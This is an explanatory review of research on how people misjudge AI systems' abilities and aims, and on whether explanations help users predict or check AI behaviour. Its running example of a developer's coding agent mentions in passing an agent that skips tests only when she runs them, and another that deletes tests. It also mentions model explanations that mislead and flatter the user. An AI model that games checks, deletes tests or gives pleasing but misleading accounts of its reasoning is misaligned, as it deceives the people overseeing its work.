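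The agent's behaviour matters most for trust, because that is what Ruth is exposed to. Researchers could ask her to predict what the agent will do next and check whether she is right. They could also check whether the agent's actions fit what Ruth does, for example whether it skips the tests only when she runs them. Researchers can make both checks without settling whether the agent has a mental model.

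## Why do people misjudge an AI's abilities and aims?

People who can see the results of an AI's work have the evidence they need to judge it, but in experiments, they learn from that evidence slowly. Without evidence, they tend to assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for an AI, and that it would make much the same choices as they would.

### Learning slowly

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 adults in the United States do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The tasks were finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. People did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. In each round,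 people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Biswas and colleagues compared these beliefs with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They used the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of imagined earlier observations. If a person starts with α imagined successes and β imagined failures, and then sees s successes in t rounds, her belief should be

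(α + s) / (α + β + t).

Suppose Ruth, the developer who counts her agent's successes, starts the grammar task expecting the AI to succeed 80 percent of the time. She holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen the AI succeed 8 times and fail twice. After one failure, her estimate should fall to 8/11, or 73 percent. After ten rounds with three successes, it should be 11/20, or 55 percent. Even an ideal learner would still be far above the true rate of 30 percent, because the ten imagined rounds count as much as the ten real ones.

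The researchers tested how firmly people held their starting beliefs by asking what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Ruth would say 9/11 and 8/11. The gap is always 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of imagined observations, so Ruth's gap of 1/11 means that n is 10.

People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the ideal learner's. Psychologists call this conservative updating. If Ruth saw the AI fail seven times in ten on the grammar task and updated half as far as the ideal learner, she would estimate its success rate at 67.5 percent instead of 55.

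The benchmark comes from people's own answers to the two hypothetical questions, so the result means they changed their minds about half as much as those answers implied. Many people answered those questions inconsistently, and the main estimate uses fewer than half of the rounds. Random errors in the answers could also make people look slower to learn than they were. Still, other ways of handling the inconsistent answers gave similar estimates, from 0.47 to 0.49.

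This could be consistent with the older finding that operators' trust falls sharply after a failure, because the estimate averages over successes and failures, and people may react more strongly to failures. People also saw the right answer immediately after every round, which would have helped them learn.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

People also carried their beliefs over to the next task. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than someone else's started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is too strict for real AI systems, because a model that does one thing well is often good in general. In this experiment, though, carry-over could only mislead people. Those who had just finished the grammar task, where the AI did worst,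 always went on to a task on which it did better.

In a trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people treated an AI's abilities as closely related. We would expect people who do this to carry their judgment of an AI at one task over to other tasks. For example, a developer may see her agent write excellent documentation and then expect too much of its database work.

People who were more willing to trust automation also started out more optimistic about this AI. Their starting belief was 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust. People who knew more about AI in general were also more optimistic at the start.

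These beliefs affected what people did. In a statistical model that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, each 10-point increase in belief in the AI was associated with about 21 percent higher odds of letting it answer, and each 10-point increase in self-confidence with about 14 percent lower odds. People who overestimate the AI will therefore tend to rely on it too much, even if they act sensibly on their beliefs.

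Beliefs do not explain all reliance on AI, however. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent did so when given the task. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Few of them are likely to have doubted that they could do this alone.

### What people infer from a single answer

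Nobody can test an AI on every job, so people have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants rated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their rating. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

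For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their minds; seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not change what they expected on arithmetic. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model that they trained on the judgements collected so far, to look for pairs that would change people's minds. The results showed that people generalise in fairly consistent ways. Given one case in which a person revised her rating and one in which she did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method based only on whether the first answer was right.

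According to BERT's predictions, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). Question difficulty also seems to matter. If an AI gets a simple question about colour right, people hardly change their view of whether it can answer a complex one about chemistry, but they are more likely to change it if the AI gets the simple question wrong. One participant explained a lower rating by saying that the AI "had a problem with an easy question".

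Someone who fails at easy things will usually fail at hard ones, so it is sensible to judge a person's ability at hard tasks by how they do on easy ones. This works less well for language models. Llama-2, a model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It tracked which footballer was playing in which position, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

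In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues told participants that some answers came from people and some from AIs, but not which were which. Participants' expectations matched later answers better when those answers came from people. This is the most direct evidence that the way people generalise works better for other people than for AIs, but the experiment covered only school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, and the human answers came from 15 test-takers.

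### Why a more capable AI can mislead more

A more capable AI may make more errors in practice than a less capable one if people misjudge where its abilities end. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The second model does so well on multivariable calculus that the user trusts it with all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

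To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers tested eight of them, and used BERT to predict what people would expect of each after seeing one of its answers. If b is a person's belief that the AI will be right, she scores

b if the AI is right, and w(1 − b) if it is wrong.

The weight w depends on how sure she needs to be before she uses the AI. The weight is 1 if she uses the AI whenever she thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and 99 if she needs to be 99 percent sure. Dividing the total by the highest possible score gives a figure between 0 and 1.

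At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569, and Alpaca, one of the smallest, scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99 percent threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can give people false confidence.

The reversal is real but small, and it does not show that GPT-4's users would have received more wrong answers than Alpaca's. At the 99 percent threshold, almost all the weight falls on the questions that the AI got wrong, so the score mainly reflects how much people doubted the AI on those questions. They doubted all eight models too little, giving each roughly a 60 percent chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. Because the score is relative to each model's own highest possible total, it does not count how many mistakes a model made. GPT-4's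 mistakes surprised people slightly more than Alpaca's did, but GPT-4 made fewer of them.

### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked more closely at the role of difficulty. Like Kelly and colleagues, they draw on item response theory, in which a student's success depends on ability and difficulty. They suggest that people judge AI in the same way, but substitute the difficulty that a question has for humans. In their model,

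perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI).

Here λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, the person knows what is hard for the AI, and when λ is 1, she assumes that the same things are hard for the AI as for people.

Researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school exams. It answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for an average person. Unlike people, it did about equally well on easy and hard questions. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate its chance of answering correctly. They gave it about a 90 percent chance on the easiest questions and 65 percent on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

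The participants then saw how ChatGPT had answered one question, and could revise their prediction for another. A success raised their expectations more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. This would have been reasonable if they were judging a human student, but how hard a question was for people was almost no help in judging ChatGPT's ability.

Such mistakes may persist even with experience. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a person or to an AI, and learned after each decision whether the answer was right. People got 78 percent of the blue questions and 23 percent of the green ones right, while the AI got 66 percent of each. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more questions of each colour. The best choice is to give the blue questions to people and the green ones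 to the AI, which gets an average of 72 percent right, compared with 66 percent for giving everything to the AI and about 50 percent for giving everything to people.

Dreyfuss and Raux expected many people to give the AI everything or nothing. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard questions may conclude that it is more able overall, and so must be better at easy ones too. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants gave it everything and 55 percent made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" and avoided wording that made it sound like a person, only 15 percent gave it everything and 73 percent made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that making an AI seem human encourages people to judge it by human standards.

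Projection can also cause undertrust. Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and is usually accurate. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some saw a mistake that a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy by explaining where in the car to put it. Others saw a stranger mistake, like answering the same question with information about baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. But after the strange mistakes, people's beliefs about Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent more than after the humanlike ones, and their trust fell 75 percent more. Of those who saw the strange mistakes, 39 percent chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others.

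### Do newer models still surprise people?

These experiments used older models, and many of the specific failures no longer occur. The evidence is limited and mixed on whether people still judge how hard a task is for newer models by how hard it is for humans.

The tasks that are hard for people still differ from those that are hard for AIs. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), recent models added small numbers correctly every time and decoded letters with 94 percent accuracy, but did much worse at tasks such as counting the zeros in a picture. Economists usually treat addition as more demanding than counting zeros. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a small change in wording can also make a model fail, so even someone who knows its average performance may not know when to use it.

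But how hard a task is for people is sometimes a good guide to how well an AI will do it. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models did better on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible, and those ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own stated confidence did. Projection is therefore a mistake only where people and AI find different tasks hard. An expert may judge an AI quite well within her field by using her own sense of what is hard.

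The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues comes closest to repeating the test with a newer kind of AI. People's bids for the AI did not depend significantly on whether it had failed on simple or complex diagrams. In an unplanned analysis, however, the difficulty of the failed diagrams did matter to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues suggest that such people have weaker expectations to begin with. The others may have already learned that AIs can fail at easy things, though an unplanned analysis is weak evidence for this.

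Knowing this in general may not prevent misjudgment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers make the same kind of inference. When a model answers like a person in one study, they may expect it to do so in related ones. But a model can define a metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one, which few people who understood the definition would do.

### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

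Some decisions have no right answer. How much risk to take, or how generous to be to an unhappy customer, depends on what the person wants. A competent AI that makes such a decision for her may still choose something she would not have chosen.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people know how an AI would choose for them. In January 2025, they had 300 people make nine decisions with small sums of real money at stake. The same people then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, if someone told it to decide for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10 percent. The AI was GPT-4o. It knew nothing about the particular user, so its choices could not reflect anyone's personal preferences. The table gives the averages for three of the decisions. (In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both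 cooperate, but each gains by not cooperating.)

| Decision | People chose | People predicted the AI would choose | The AI chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In these three decisions, the AI was more generous, bet less and cooperated much less than people expected. But it bet more than expected in another gamble, which had a 50 percent chance of returning 2.5 times the stake. It bet 123 of its 200 tokens, when people had predicted about 97. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was far closer to what people had chosen than to what the AI chose. On a scale where 0 is the human average and 1 is the AI's, the average predictions ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic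 projection.

Individuals also expected the AI to choose as they had, which the researchers call self-projection. For every 10 extra tokens a person gave the stranger, they predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more, with a range of 1.5 to 4.9 across the nine decisions. When people had to predict how the AI would share 200 tokens, a decision they had not faced, those who had been generous in similar decisions again expected it to give more, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers.

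Some self-projection may be reasonable. The AI learned from what people wrote, so what seems sensible to people is some evidence of what it will do. A person who has little idea how the AI will choose can therefore treat her own choice as one piece of evidence. But the people in the experiment differed widely, so one person's choice should not count for much.

In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of humans instead of an AI. Self-projection was about as strong, but the average predictions were much more accurate. So people seem to project themselves onto anyone whose choices they have to predict, but their average prediction is wrong when they are predicting an AI.

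### What misjudging an AI's aims can cost

He and colleagues combine the two biases in one formula. A person expects the AI to choose

ρ × (her own ideal) + (1 − ρ) × (the average person's ideal) + r × b,

where b is the AI's bias, meaning how far its real choice lies from the average person's ideal. The number ρ is the strength of self-projection, and r is the share of the AI's bias that she foresees. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1.

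Suppose Ruth can let an agent decide how much compensation to offer customers who complain. Let ω be the amount the average person would consider right in a given case minus the usual payment, in units of $10. Across cases, ω has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ruth would pay one unit more than the average person in every case, so her ideal payment, also measured relative to the usual one, is ω + 1. On the same scale, the agent pays ω + b, where b is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, so its mean bias is 0 and its mean squared bias is 1. Ruth's loss in each case is the square of the difference between what the customer gets and what she would have wanted.

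The difference between the agent's payment and Ruth's ideal is b − 1, which is either 0 or −2. The squares are 0 and 4, so she loses 2 on average.

If ρ and r are both 0.5, she expects the agent to pay ω + 0.5 + 0.5b. The difference she foresees is 0.5b − 0.5, which is either 0 or −1, so she expects to lose only 0.5. In general, when the mean bias is zero and her preferences lie θ units from the average person's, the loss she expects is

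r² × (mean squared bias) + (1 − ρ)² × θ².

With θ = 1 this gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while accurate beliefs would give 1 + 1 = 2.

She could instead pay every customer her usual amount without reading the complaint, but this ignores how cases differ and loses 1, the variance of ω. Or she could read each complaint and choose the amount herself, which we assume takes time worth more than 1.

| What Ruth does | The loss she expects | The real loss |
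|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent decide | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pays a fixed amount without reading | 1 | 1 |
| Reads each complaint | More than 1 | More than 1 |

Ruth picks the agent and loses twice as much as she would have by paying a fixed amount. She judges its competence correctly, but her two biases together make it look like the best choice. With either bias alone, she would have expected to lose 1.25 by delegating and would have kept the decision.

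### How better alignment can make users worse off

He and colleagues also show that making an AI's choices closer to what people want can hurt users who misperceive the AI. For example, suppose Ruth now has average preferences and the agent always overpays by the same amount. She still foresees only half its bias, and reading the complaints still costs more than 1.

If the agent overpays by 2.1 units, she expects it to overpay by half that, so she expects to lose 1.05², or about 1.1. She would lose only 1 by paying a fixed amount, so she does not use the agent. An update then reduces the bias to 1.9 units. Now she expects to lose 0.95², or about 0.9, and lets the agent decide. She actually loses 1.9², or about 3.6, which leaves her much worse off than before the update, even though the agent has improved in every case.

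The update harms her only because it leads her to delegate. If she had already been using the agent, the update would have helped her, and if she had known the agent's real bias, she would have kept paying the fixed amount. When the bias is between 1 and 2 units, she delegates even though a fixed payment would be better for her. Once further improvement brings the bias below 1 unit, the agent is better than a fixed payment.

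Self-projection has a similar effect on people with unusual preferences. Suppose the agent always pays what the average person would want, and users project half of their own preferences onto it. A user whose ideal is 1.9 units from the average will delegate and lose about 3.6. A user 2.1 units away will notice that the agent doesn't suit her, pay a fixed amount instead, and lose only 1.

These results come from a model, and the experiment measured only what people expected, not whether they would delegate the decision. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. People could delegate to an AI that had learned from their choices or to one that followed their written description of what they wanted. Eighty-two percent of participants picked the AI they expected to match their preferences at least as well as the other. But those who picked the AI that followed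 their description believed, on average, that it was the better match, when it was actually the worse one.

People may be even less able to judge an AI they helped to build. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes agents meant to represent a person's views. One participant felt that the agent had captured their real view, although an independent assessment found little match with the opinion they had stated. The paper suggests that people may read general statements as personal ones, as they do with horoscopes, and that some may move towards the agent's position. A person who did so would end up agreeing with the agent even if it had misrepresented their original view.

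Mistakes about an AI's aims can also make people trust it too little. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Manoli and others in which people who had seen one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AIs in general, generalising more strongly than people do after seeing a human behave harmfully. If the same happened in an office, a more honest agent could lose its colleagues' trust because another agent had deleted tests.

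### Which misjudgements might fade

He and colleagues think anthropomorphic projection may do less harm with future models. If an AI chooses much as people do, people who expect this will predict its choices correctly. But more capable models will not automatically choose more like people. When the researchers compared people's predictions with the choices of four models, the predictions matched the two smaller models more closely.

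Self-projection is likely to last longer, because it does not depend on how good the AI is. If people with different preferences all expect the same AI to choose as they would, some of them must be wrong. An AI that adapts to its user reduces the problem, but it still lacks any information she has not given it. Experience may not help much either. Frequent users of AI projected themselves onto it about as strongly as other people did, and their predictions were no more accurate. However, this compares different people at one time, so it does not show whether someone would project less after months of seeing how an AI's choices differed from her own.

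When people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for them, they can overtrust the AI on tasks they find easy. This overtrust will decrease as AIs improve at those tasks. If an AI can do nearly everything in a field, the remaining danger is undertrust, since people may still keep the tasks they find hardest for themselves.

Carry-over and slow updating come from how people learn, so a better AI will not remove them. It may even give people fewer failures to learn from. If Ruth's agent succeeds on 99 percent of changes, there is about an 82 percent chance that it will make 20 in a row without a failure. She will rightly think well of the agent, but she may work with it for months without finding out which jobs it fails on.

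## Do explanations help people predict what an AI teammate will do?

An explanation of how an agent makes decisions might reveal which tasks it fails at before anyone has seen it fail. Lewis and colleagues argue that showing the operator of an automated weapon the targets near it would help her predict what it will do more than telling her that it is 90 percent effective. They test explanations of this kind with a program that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

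### A game-playing agent and its saliency maps

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots for points and avoiding ghosts. Nobody gave the program the rules. It received images of the screen and changes in the score, and learned by trial and error which moves led to more points. This method is called deep reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues used a game because robots face the similar problem of turning raw sensor data into actions.

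A neural network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible move, giving less weight to later rewards. This estimate is the move's Q-value, written Q(s, a) for move a in situation s, and the program makes the move with the highest Q-value. A person can't tell from the Q-value alone which parts of the screen it depends on.

To find out, the researchers paint over one object with the background colour and have the network value the same move again. The object's influence is

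w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a),

where sₒ is the screen without the object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network values a move downwards at 120 points. If the value falls to 90 when the researchers hide the dots below, the dots have an influence of +30. If it rises to 150 when they hide a ghost, the ghost has an influence of −30. An object saliency map shades each object according to its influence, with the positive ones dark.

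*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early paper on these maps, used examples from the game to argue that they explain the program's choices. But a map can look convincing in an example without helping anyone predict the next move. Each map concerns the value of one move, so if a dot raises the value of two moves equally, the map doesn't show why the program chooses one over the other.

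### What people could predict from the maps

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, first reported an experiment in which 40 students used the saliency maps for two tasks. In the matching task, students watched a five-second clip of the game twice, looked at three maps and judged whether they came from that clip. Half the time the maps came from another clip, in which the character was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. The students were right 61.0 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They improved from 56.5 percent in the first half of the task to 65.5 percent in the second, so people can learn to get some information from the maps.

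In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before the character had to choose a direction. Half of the students then saw three screenshots of the last moments, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same moments. The students with maps predicted the move correctly 58.0 percent of the time and those with screenshots did so 56.5 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference.

In their later chapter, Lewis and colleagues write that such predictions "worked no better than chance", but they don't report what the chance level was. Walls limited where the character could go, so the odds of guessing right varied from trial to trial. If there had always been just two possible directions, guessing would have been right half the time, and both groups beat that by almost three standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of random variation in an average). It is therefore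 safer to compare the map group with the screenshot group than with chance. People could probably predict the character's moves a little, but no better with maps than with screenshots.

The comparison put the maps at some disadvantage. Students who saw the maps could not see the walls in those frames or clearly identify the objects, and had only two practice trials. Iyer and colleagues called maps and screenshots "equally helpful" and thought longer training might improve the results. Testing a group that saw both would also have been useful.

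On the ninth trial, the maps seem to have prevented a natural mistake. The character was moving down, with a cherry to its left and dots below. Of the students with screenshots, 75 percent predicted that it would turn left, and nearly all of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Of those with maps, on which the dots were dark, 60 percent correctly predicted that it would keep going down. The maps also helped on the third trial, but the screenshots worked better on the second. Some differences will arise by chance, and none of these three would pass the stricter threshold often used for ten comparisons. But there was good evidence that the effect of the maps varied between trials (p = 0.005). A user would therefore need to know when to consult the map, and the experiment doesn't show how to determine that.

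### Satisfying explanations

People tend to prefer explanations that give a purpose. They would rather hear that a robot turned to avoid a collision than that turning raised its long-run chance of reaching a goal, even if both are true. Lewis and colleagues therefore turned the maps into sentences. They used rules to pick out important objects near the character and fill in a template, producing sentences such as "The Pac-Man moves up to eat the dot above her". The researchers also trained a neural network to write similar sentences.

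Seventeen people did the matching and prediction tasks with the rule-based sentences, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the students who had used maps. In a separate online survey, people found the sentences slightly more satisfying than the maps. On a 7-point scale, the rule-based sentences averaged 5.11, against 4.89 for the maps, and the neural network's sentences averaged 5.08, against 4.93 for the maps. People who rated a sentence could also see the map and the screenshot, so they may have been rewarding the extra information.

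A sentence about eating dots attributes a human motive to the program, which has only learned which moves raise its score. The motive and the score usually lead to the same move, but when they don't, a natural-sounding purpose can make the program seem more predictable than it is. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people may come to trust such agents on performance alone, without being able to predict their actions or notice when they are wrong. This is a warning that their experiments did not test, since they did not measure trust. If the warning is right, people can base trust in these agents on their record, but that trust cannot be intrinsic, because intrinsic trust requires understanding how the agents reason.

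### When the AI writes its own explanation

Today's language models can explain themselves in fluent text without anyone having to write rules or draw maps. But their explanations are not guaranteed to start from a measurement of what influenced the answer, as the sentences in the Pac-Man experiments did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these explanations may be coherent but misleading, for instance because the model tends to please the user. The same model can also give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice.

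An explanation that misdescribes a model's inner workings might still help people predict what the model will do. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. If Ruth's coding agent explains that it renamed a database column to match the other tables, she will expect it to rename the next mismatched column too.

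Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants read a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. Hong and Roth call the accuracy gain modest and uneven, but the confidence gain was large, so people may have become overconfident.

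Participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. Some participants found a criterion in the explanation that also answered the next question. For example, one read that American schools offer free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students and applied this to a question about who is guaranteed a lunch. Others relied on a detail that turned out not to matter. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant expected the model to call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

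The results are better when other AIs make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as

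(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 0.30. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37 and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that other models lack.

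Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

It is unclear how far these encouraging results apply to people working with agents. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. The kind of task also matters. Mayne and colleagues used cases described by a short list of features, and changed no more than two features in most of them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, which are more like an agent's everyday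 work. The models' ordinary explanations did not help other models predict what they would do. After being trained to explain themselves better, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had presumably been predicting well without them.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Even if people can't predict an AI's mistakes, an explanation might help them notice a mistake once the AI has made it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using questions too hard for their participants to solve. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of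 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer, with a different one for each group.

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
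| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. Overall, they judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but these results support that less clearly than the researchers suggest. The lower acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due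 to chance.

The participants' opinions of the explanations give a stronger reason for caution. They said that 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, and they had nothing to do with how the first model reached its answer. As with the Pac-Man sentences, how much people like an explanation is a poor guide to what they have learned from it. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong.

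A larger experiment shows more clearly that explanations can increase overreliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a supposed AI called Theta. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. (People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

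Links to sources worked better. With sources and no explanation, people agreed with 73.4 percent of right answers and 68.2 percent of wrong ones. With both, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9 percent. An explanation may make people feel they don't need to look further.

People also caught more errors when an explanation contradicted itself. One explanation contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the gap may reflect other differences between the questions.

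Sources helped partly because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to earlier evidence that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer. Most people in Kim's experiment could not have noticed whether the sources supported the answer, since 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. Better links may not change behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence lowered people's trust in the AI but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

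### When explanations make checking cheap

People may ignore evidence because examining it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile if

q × v > c,

where q is the probability that the AI is wrong, v is the value of catching the mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one in ten of the agent's changes is faulty and each fault that Ruth misses takes an hour to repair. Checking then pays only if it takes less than six minutes. An explanation that takes twenty minutes to read won't help her, but one that lets her see the fault in a minute will.

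Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time. In some versions it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. The highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, but made no difference in small and medium ones.

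A description of the same path in words ("left, left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In another version, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent, as the formula predicts.

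A highlighted path works because it is almost a proof. Anyone can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit, without knowing how the AI found it. Ruth's agent could provide something similar by including a test that fails on the old refund code and passes on the new code. But the mazes were a favourable case because every mistake was visible. A language model can give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer, and a test can pass because it tests the wrong thing.

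Being able to check one piece of an AI's work also doesn't mean people can predict the next. For example, people can't tell from a path through one maze which exit the AI will suggest in another.

### Telling people about an AI's limitations

Developers can tell people in advance where an AI goes wrong, instead of explaining each answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 laypeople in the United Kingdom in October 2025. Each person judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesion images. Every image came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a saliency map.

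Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's assessments. A second group saw examples of confident assessments, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

The group that received this warning gave the highest trust ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, its members rated their trust in the individual assessments at 0.731 on average, compared with 0.668 for people who had seen no examples. This was the only significant difference between groups on that measure. The examples, rather than the warning, may account for much of it, because people who saw both kinds of example without the warning gave an average rating of about 0.71, which is not significantly different from 0.731.

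Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six measures of the AI's performance to judge whether the higher trust was appropriate. On three of the six, the group that received the warning and the group without examples differed significantly in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance. The groups did not differ on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI after the researchers adjusted for people's background and general willingness to trust.

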